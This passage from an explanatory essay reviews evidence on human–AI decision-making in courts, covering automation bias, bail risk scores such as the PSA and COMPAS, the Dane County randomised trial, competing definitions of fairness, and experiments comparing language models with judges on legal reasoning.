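Most of those experiments predate today's language models, and the average may already have been shifting. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, few of which were in the first set. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also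 tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. This is good evidence that more capable AI has not removed the loss, but only weak evidence that the loss has grown, because the confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap.

The 2024 analysis found no significant difference when the AI explained its answer, but in the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone. Dividing the work between human and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these associations as ideas to test in further experiments, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Results also varied so much between experiments that we can infer little about any particular courtroom from either average.

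The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. By contrast, over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review showed one person a recommendation and let that person make the final decision. The legal equivalent of pooling answers would be a panel of appeal judges that counted a model's vote, which few people propose.

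### The control problem

People who monitor a machine tend to do it less well as the machine gets better. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this problem, known as the control problem, since around 1980, when they encountered it in aircraft and industrial plants. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the human who has to step in.

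People struggle to supervise a machine partly because even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. They also cannot check a decision in real time when the machine makes it faster and from more data than they could. Their skills fade without practice, and they reasonably stop checking a system that is nearly always right. This happens to both experts and novices, and training doesn't help much. When a system fails often, people stay alert and catch more of its failures.

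People stay on guard with a plainly unreliable tool, and a nearly perfect one needs little supervision. The most dangerous system to supervise is therefore one that works well enough that people relax but still fails often enough to do harm. A driver supervising a Level 2 car may be in that position. A judge has more time than a driver, but a long list of cases can use it up.

Better algorithms also make the judge's task harder, even if the judge is equally careful. Suppose a new algorithm gets only 50 of the 1,000 cases wrong and the judge shares half of those errors. The judge can now rescue 25 cases and spoil 225, so *r* must be more than nine times *w* to reduce errors. The judge who improved matters earlier, with *r* at 0.6 and *w* at 0.2, would now raise the number of errors from 50 to 80.

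A completely complacent judge, who never overrides the algorithm, would leave the total at 50, so complacency harms accuracy less than meddling does. Complacency still matters because a court may have adopted the algorithm on the understanding that someone would catch its mistakes, and because defendants take the judge's signature to mean that a person considered the case. But American judges often override today's risk scores, so complacency doesn't seem to be the main problem with them.

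One response to the control problem is to use tools that are too limited for anyone to trust blindly but still provide useful information, such as a pattern drawn from a million old cases. A points-based risk score arguably fits that description, though it would protect less against blind trust if it improved. Another response is to wait until a system is almost perfect before relying on it. Most recent research focuses instead on changing how the human and the algorithm work together.

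### Deciding before seeing the advice

A judge who reaches a view before seeing the algorithm's score has at least considered the facts that the score leaves out. Requiring this order as a safeguard is called cognitive forcing. Experimenters often use the same order to measure how far advice changes people's minds. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied advice from several AIs at once, participants made a prediction, rated their confidence, read the advice and then decided.

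*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But in the tests closest to a bail hearing, where 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They were especially ineffective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

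Deciding first can also make people stubborn. All seven of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used this order, and in the four failures clinicians stuck to their own mistakes. In the terms of the worked example, deciding first probably raises both *r* and *w*. It should help people who tend to defer to the machine but do little for people who are overconfident in their own view.

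### Giving advice only sometimes

If people are poor at telling good advice from bad, the system could filter some of it for them. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. For each of 50 real defendants, participants estimated the chance that the defendant had broken the terms of pretrial release. One group made an estimate, always saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. In another group, a second model compared the participant's first estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only when doing so seemed likely to help.

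On a scale where 1 is perfect and large errors are penalised more heavily, people without advice scored 0.719. Those who always saw the algorithm's advice scored 0.770, those who saw it selectively scored 0.781, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. On a simpler scale with a lighter penalty for large errors, the selective group scored 0.622 and beat the algorithm, which scored about 0.60. Whether this counts as complementarity therefore depends on how much worse one large error is than several small ones. Another group saw the algorithm's estimate exactly when it was better than their own, which requires knowing the outcome in advance. This group beat the algorithm on both scales, so the participants' judgment did add something to the algorithm's.

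Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Participants who received it wrongly rated fewer safe defendants as risky than those who always saw the algorithm's estimate (23% against 38%), but they missed more of the defendants who did break their terms (51% against 42%). A real court that used this design would be accepting that trade-off, and software designers would presumably make the choice unless someone else intervened. The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, so they had almost no access to *U*.

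A related design has the system withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), this only partly restored the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw wrong advice, although engineers have often assumed that people then decide as if there were no AI. The study gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time by themselves, 50% when they saw its mistaken prediction, and 55% when they instead saw a message that the AI was deferring to them.

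The remaining harm was concentrated in undertreatment. Clinicians left 31% of treatable conditions untreated when they worked alone and 42% when the system deferred, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not a prediction either way. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. A judge who is used to seeing a violence flag might likewise take its absence as a sign that a defendant is not dangerous. The increase was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, which suggests that practice could help, although that group also differed in age and training. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system would choose less accurately.

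Withholding advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on personal finance decisions in which the AI gave sound advice but, for one group, skipped some decisions at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it came only sometimes, apparently because they tired less of reconciling it with their own views. Other participants tended to accept less. Judges probably resemble the self-declared experts, so they might give a tool's advice more weight if they received it at fewer hearings, which would be desirable only if the advice were good.

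### Making disagreement visible

A recommendation alone gives a judge little basis for questioning it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an alternative called Evaluative AI, which presents the evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one. In a bail case, it might list the facts favouring release and those favouring detention. The judge could then notice that nobody has recorded why the defendant missed court.

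A language model can give different answers to the same question, but a chat window shows only one. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" to help decide whether an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that his experiment was more brittle than it looked and that a better interface would have revealed this sooner. They favour software that runs a question many times, saves the results and displays them side by side with the differences highlighted. They also fear that judges will consult AI mostly in hard cases, where the judges feel least sure and the model may be least reliable.

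A display of twelve answers seems clearly better than a chat window, since a judge who sees them split seven to five will not mistake any one of them for the meaning of a word. But twelve identical answers could all be wrong, and their agreement might reassure the judge more than a single answer would. An experiment with judges would be needed to find out whether they decide better with such a display.

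How easily the judge can check a claim probably matters more than how much explanation the system gives. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link to the paragraph of a precedent that supports a proposition makes checking easier in this way. An account of how nine factors combined to give a score of 5 may not, because it doesn't help the judge find out whether this defendant will come back to court.

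### Dividing the cases or the work

All these designs assume that a person decides every case. Without that assumption, the best results often come from dividing the cases between the person and the algorithm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether factual statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. When a well-calibrated AI puts the chance at 95%, following it gives the right answer 95% of the time. People improved accuracy on statements where the AI was unsure, but where it was confident they did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they put too much faith in their own information.

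The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate in those cases made almost no difference. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar similarly concluded from an experiment with radiologists that, unless people can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, cases should go either to a human or to the AI and rarely to a human with AI help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found the highest accuracy with a rule that accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident and kept the person's answer otherwise. That accuracy was calculated by recombining existing answers, with nobody working under the rule, and the paper warns that a model can be confidently wrong.

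Agarwal and colleagues found a more encouraging result for courts that require a human decision in every case. When no decisions could be automated, people did significantly better with the AI's estimate than without it, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability.

Their 2026 update also estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the experiment's AI and a leading model in 2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still left some statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. In fact-checking, though, people rarely know anything that the AI could not look up. In court, a defendant may be the only person who knows why she missed a hearing, and even a better model cannot use her explanation until somebody asks for it and writes it down.

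This favours dividing the work within a case, as researchers on the control problem also tend to recommend. Software would do the parts it does almost perfectly, such as assembling a criminal record and checking dates, and the judge would do the rest without having to supervise the software. The direct evidence is thin. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review fixed in advance who did which part, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance, though the 2026 update points the same way. Bail decisions are also hard to divide cleanly. If software estimates the risk and the judge hears the defendant's explanation, somebody still has to decide how much the explanation should change the estimate.

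## Have risk scores improved judges' decisions?

Bail is an unusually good test of whether an algorithm helps a judge, because courts can see whether a released defendant comes back. In the trial with the fullest results, giving judges a risk score changed some decisions but had no detectable effect on missed hearings or new crime. A well-known simulation suggests that an algorithm deciding alone could do much better than judges.

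### What the scores predict

The PSA and COMPAS are probably the best-known American risk scores. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates the risk of reoffending, and its use at sentencing led to the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which owns COMPAS, publishes little about how it works. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it computes something close to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it may not be much more sophisticated than the PSA.

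The six pretrial tools mentioned earlier had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of nine sentencing tools, where AUCs ranged from 0.42, worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

A risk score with an AUC of 0.7 ranks a defendant who would offend if released above one who would not in 70% of such pairs, but most of the people a court detains using it could still be people who would not offend. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new offence if released, and a court detains the 250 with the highest scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the court would detain about 110 people who would offend and about 140 who would not. Detaining 250 people at random would include only about 62 who would offend, so the score does help.

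The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A tool could rank them well and still overstate everybody's risk, so researchers also check calibration, which means checking whether, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend. Few validation studies report this. Most measure reoffending by rearrests or convictions, which depend partly on how heavily an area is policed. Missed hearings are a more reliable outcome to measure because courts record them directly.

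A risk score's performance can also vary from place to place. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advised officials to limit their use of the PSA's score for missed court dates when deciding what services to provide.

### What jailed defendants would have done

The selective labels problem makes it hard to compare any of these tools with a judge. Imagine 100 defendants with the same score. A judge releases 60, of whom 15 commit a new offence, and jails the other 40. Those 40 might not have offended at the same 25% rate, because the judge may have jailed them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 might have offended if released, so the true rate for all 100 lies between 15% and 55%.

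A randomised trial solves part of this problem. If chance decides which cases come with a score, the two groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble. If judges who see the score release more of these defendants, they must be imposing cash bail on fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in unnecessary cash bail decisions between the groups, even though they can't count those decisions in either group.

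### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

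The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the enrolled cases. The version of their paper published in September 2025 still uses these interim data. An earlier version includes the full comparison between the judge's decisions and the PSA's recommendations.

| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
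|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Share in agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it, so its influence was much smaller than the first figure alone might suggest. The judge issued 705 signature bonds in each group, so the PSA changed who got them more than how many were issued. Even after seeing a recommendation for cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond 48% of the time.

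These changes did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. In the slightly earlier data that Imai, Jiang and colleagues used, 22.4% of cases without the PSA and 21.3% of cases with it had a signature bond followed by new criminal activity. Signature bonds with no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the PSA and 53.1% with it. By the reasoning above, unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Both changes slightly favour the PSA, but chance could easily produce them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in either kind of error in their updated data, overall or by race or sex.

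They then estimated how the PSA would have done alone. No case in the trial was decided by an algorithm alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for its performance. These limits still show that it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also too harsh when given the same recorded facts.

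Whether the judge was better overall depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. The judge was better if one unnecessary cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. If it is less bad than that, as someone who cares mainly about preventing crime might think, the data don't show whether the judge was better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. Their best rule was to show it only when the missed-court and new-crime scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Following this rule would reduce the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

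### Final results

The final results support the same conclusion. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found modest but statistically significant changes in decisions. For example, among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. The trial also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

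Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than people who scored low. The other is that the bail decision made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

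The second explanation would limit the effect of even an excellent score. If the PSA changed about 6 decisions in 100, and bail affected the behaviour of about 5 defendants in 100, only about 3 cases in 1,000 would involve both, assuming the two were unrelated. A trial of this size could not detect an effect that small. The null result therefore partly reflects cash bail's effect on defendants, and a similar score might make more difference where the decision has larger effects.

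A second trial, in Utah, shows that the PSA isn't always harsher than judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from the papers without a hearing. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, but judges ordered it in only 18% when they did not see the PSA and 24% when they did. Judges' agreement with the PSA rose from about 42% to 48%, much the same change as in Dane County.

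Because local tables turn the scores into recommendations, the same scoring system can be stricter than judges in one place and more lenient in another. In Utah, too, the case for showing judges the PSA depends on values, and it is stronger the more harm someone attributes to cash bail itself.

Imai and colleagues also object to basing bail on risk alone. A risk score estimates what will happen if a court releases someone without cash bail. It doesn't show whether bail would stop that person from offending, make no difference, or make their behavior worse. They propose "triage scores" that would account for the effect of each decision, though they have not built one for courts to use.

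### A simulation that favours the algorithm

The simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives a very different impression, with up to 24.7% less crime or 41.9% less jailing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to deal with selective labels. New York courts assigned cases at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released some defendants similar to those strict judges jailed, and the behaviour of those released shows roughly what the jailed ones would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

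The study found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people charged with minor offenses and treating low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it followed their usual pattern with less inconsistency.

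Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe work by Ashesh Rambachan, who used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm in the cases where they make such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing them in every case helped depended on the weight given to each kind of error.

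The simulation and the Dane County trial could both be right, since they tested different things. Kleinberg's team used a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees, whereas the PSA is a nine-item checklist. They also assumed that courts would always follow the model. In Dane County the judge could ignore the score and often did, so most of its possible benefits and harms never occurred.

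The goals and decisions differed too. Under New York law, judges were to focus on whether the defendant would return to court, so a prediction of that outcome is a fair basis for evaluating their decisions. Wisconsin judges must also consider other factors, such as ties to the community. In a simulation, a defendant kept in jail cannot miss a hearing, but a defendant given cash bail in Dane County may pay it and be released.

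I expect that an algorithm that replaced judges in practice would do worse than the simulation's best figures, which are upper estimates, but it might still improve on judges' decisions. Measuring any gain would require a trial in which an algorithm decided some cases by itself, and courts generally require a human to decide.

### Which judges override well

Judges differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in one American city. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

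The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. Citing the case files, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior.

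A few judges were responding to *U* and many to noise. But the study had only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, and the explanation for their success is only suggestive. A court that wanted to give such judges more freedom to override would first need enough of their past cases to tell skill from luck.

Virginia's experience with sentencing suggests that judges sometimes override risk scores for reasons other than misjudging risk. When the state abolished parole in 1994, it turned to risk assessment to keep more nonviolent offenders out of prison and make room for violent ones, according to the article *Assessing Risk*. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

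Judges departed from the recommendations systematically. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures linked to age, marital status and employment made sentences more lenient, while Black defendants got longer sentences. Leniency towards a young offender may be deliberate, since a judge can think that youth both raises the risk of reoffending and reduces the blame. The racial difference is much harder to defend. In a simulation, following the recommendations strictly would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending.

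The 2019 version of the study also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac's evidence therefore gives little support to the fear that judges will gradually let a risk score replace their own judgment. It suggests that judges can come to use a tool less unless their court keeps encouraging them to use it.

A recommendation can also influence judges more than the prediction behind it. In Kentucky, only some bail cases came with a recommendation, although the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change how much judges risk by making certain decisions. For instance, a judge may expect less blame for a released defendant's later crime if the official advice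 was to release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges apparently followed the algorithm more closely to avoid criticism, and doing so did not make the public noticeably safer.

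Wider reforms offer some more encouraging evidence. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA along with other policy changes in 2014, without an increase in missed hearings or new charges. The score may have helped by giving officials confidence to release people, but the other changes could explain much of the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight as evidence of what a score does by itself.

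### Two meanings of a fair score

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if the groups differ in the way ProPublica described.

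In a made-up example with two groups of 1,000 people, half of Group A and a fifth of Group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High score and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High score and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Low score and reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Low score and do not reoffend | 300 | 720 |

In both groups, 60% of the people who get a high score reoffend (300 of 500 in Group A and 120 of 200 in Group B). This is equal predictive value, the kind of fairness Northpointe defended. The tool also gives a high score to 60% of reoffenders in each group. But among people who do not reoffend, 40% of Group A get a high score (200 of 500), compared with 10% of Group B (80 of 800). This is the kind of unfairness ProPublica complained about.

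Suppose the designers now equalise the error rates, so that in each group the tool gives high scores to 60% of reoffenders and 20% of the rest. In Group A, 300 reoffenders and 100 others get high scores, so someone with a high score has a 75% chance of reoffending. In Group B, 120 reoffenders and 160 others get high scores, so the chance is only 43%. A judge who treated the two scores alike would be detaining people in Group B on much weaker grounds.

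The conflict follows from a short formula. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high scorers who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, then the share of harmless people who get a high score is

*t* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, this share must be higher in the group with the higher *p*. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes of this kind.

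Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that the COMPAS dispute might never have happened if people had known that the score depended largely on age and criminal history. That seems doubtful. Openness would have helped people check the score, but the same arithmetic applies to a public formula. It also applies to a human judge who sorts people into high and low risk, although a judge's error rates are usually harder to calculate.

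Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The choice is harder because the rates of reoffending are uncertain. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 50% and 20% comes from policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Most of this research uses Northpointe's kind of measure, so it largely doesn't address ProPublica's complaint.

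### Decision trees that imitate judges

Manchanda and colleagues tested a common objection to risk scores, that a score reduces a person to a few recorded facts whereas a judge considers the individual. Using 22,361 bail decisions made after hearings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, they built a decision tree for each magistrate, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21, a tree with no more than five levels of questions reproduced at least 85% of the decisions.

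This figure excludes the cases that none of the researchers' best trees could predict, which were about 18% of the total and between 2% and 33% for individual magistrates. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining 82% matches about 70% of all the decisions. Magistrates also refused release on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, in 82.5% of the original cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched most of them. The better evidence is that some trees were over 90% accurate even when refusals and grants counted equally.

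Individual attention is easiest to see in the removed cases. The researchers read a sample of 100 and found form errors, information about charges in other counties, and details from the hearing that were missing from the data. For instance, two family assault cases looked alike in the data, but the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence was worse.

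The claim that judges treat every defendant as an individual is partly right. Most of these decisions can be predicted from a few recorded facts, but a minority depend on something a score would miss. A predictable decision may still involve attention, since a magistrate could listen carefully to everyone and usually conclude that a history of warrants matters most. But a defendant in a typical case probably has less chance of changing the outcome than one would expect from an individual hearing.

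The magistrates also followed different patterns. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the decision trees for two magistrates gave opposite results in 94% of cases. Differences between judges' informal rules may therefore explain much of what looks like individual judgment across a courthouse.

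A court could respond by publishing one rule for ordinary cases and asking magistrates to explain any departure from it. That would probably make decisions more consistent. But a decision tree that copies a magistrate's decisions also copies the mistakes, so the court would need to test the rule against what defendants actually do. It would also still have to hold hearings, because the facts that set the exceptional cases apart often came out only there.

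## How do language models compare with judges?

A language model can read a whole case file and write a ruling, whereas a risk score addresses only one narrow question, so researchers can give judges and models the same file and compare their decisions. The best-known comparisons reuse two experiments that legal scholars designed for American federal judges. In both, the model followed the law more closely than the judges had, and lawyers disagree about whether that made it the better judge.

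### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran the first experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, with 31 judges, who each heard a mock appeal in an international war-crimes case. The file had four versions, in which the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the trial court's decision either fitted an earlier ruling or went against it. The earlier ruling was a fairly weak precedent, but law professors still predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character.

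The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, and never mentioned what the defendant was like. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, later tested 299 judges from seven countries on a similar appeal and also barely detected any effect of precedent.

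In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. They then tried to make it behave more like the judges, such as by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules alone.

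Law students had already produced the same result. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Their pattern of reading the documents in the file also differed from the judges'.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

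The second experiment concerns choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute that involves several states. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota and to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The accident had happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state.

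Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here was the state where both parties lived. The experimenters also swapped Kansas and Nebraska and varied which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect. In a summary Lutzi (2023) posted on a legal blog, Klerman and Spamann add that judges who should have used the standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule instead. They also say that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

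Posner and Saran put this problem to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), and it gave the legally correct answer every time. According to reports of the study, the judges did so 52% of the time overall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. o4-mini is newer than GPT-4o but scored lower, so newer models don't always give the legally correct answer more often.

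"Correct" here means matching the outcome that the experimenters fixed in advance. That is reasonable for Wyoming, where the rule leaves little room for argument. It is more doubtful for South Dakota's standard, and *Silicon Formalism* acknowledges that some of the judges' departures from the expected outcome there may have been legitimate discretion. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 100% against 77%, under the rule, which is still a large gap on a question that a competent lawyer should be able to answer.

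### Mistakes or good judgment

Posner and Saran think it may be a virtue that judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport quote them as arguing that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Posner and Saran also reason that if GPT-4o decides like a student, and students are worse judges than professionals, GPT-4o is worse than professionals too.

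The car accident case gives this argument little support. If judges had departed from the law to do justice between the parties, they would probably have favoured the more sympathetic party, but they didn't. Falling back on an older rule looks more like habit. Some judges seemed to be avoiding caps on damages, which may reflect a view about fair compensation. But Posner himself has said that some of the judges got the facts or the law wrong.

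The war-crimes appeal fits the argument better, since sympathy did influence the judges there. But a judge who has a good reason to depart from precedent should be able to state it, and none of them mentioned the defendant's character. Perhaps they didn't notice its effect, or knew that an appeal court would not accept it as a reason. Neither experiment measured whether departing from precedent led to more just results, so they don't show whether the departures were wise.

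Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, describes other ways to deal with a bad rule while still following it. If binding law compels a decision that will make a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, urge the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. A model that only returns a ruling does none of this, though a court could presumably ask it to flag results that seem unjust.

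The comparison with students is also weaker than it appears, because it rests on two factors in one case, and people can agree about those factors for different reasons. Students have recently been graded on applying doctrine, while judges have years of experience, from which they may have learned to recognize when a rule produces a bad result or to trust their first impressions.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In each experiment, following a legal rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while humans balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict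 what judges would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

This result is more worrying than the formalism alone. A court could choose the instruction, but whoever wrote it would resolve in advance, for every case, a conflict that judges now resolve case by case. However, the models varied much less than the humans, so two litigants with the same case would be more likely to get the same answer.

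### One problem and a whole docket

A model's perfect score on the car accident problem is evidence about only a very small part of a judge's work. The facts were clear, the documents were in order, and the choice was between two states. Running the model many times on the same problem gives a more precise estimate of its performance on that problem but little information about its performance on others.

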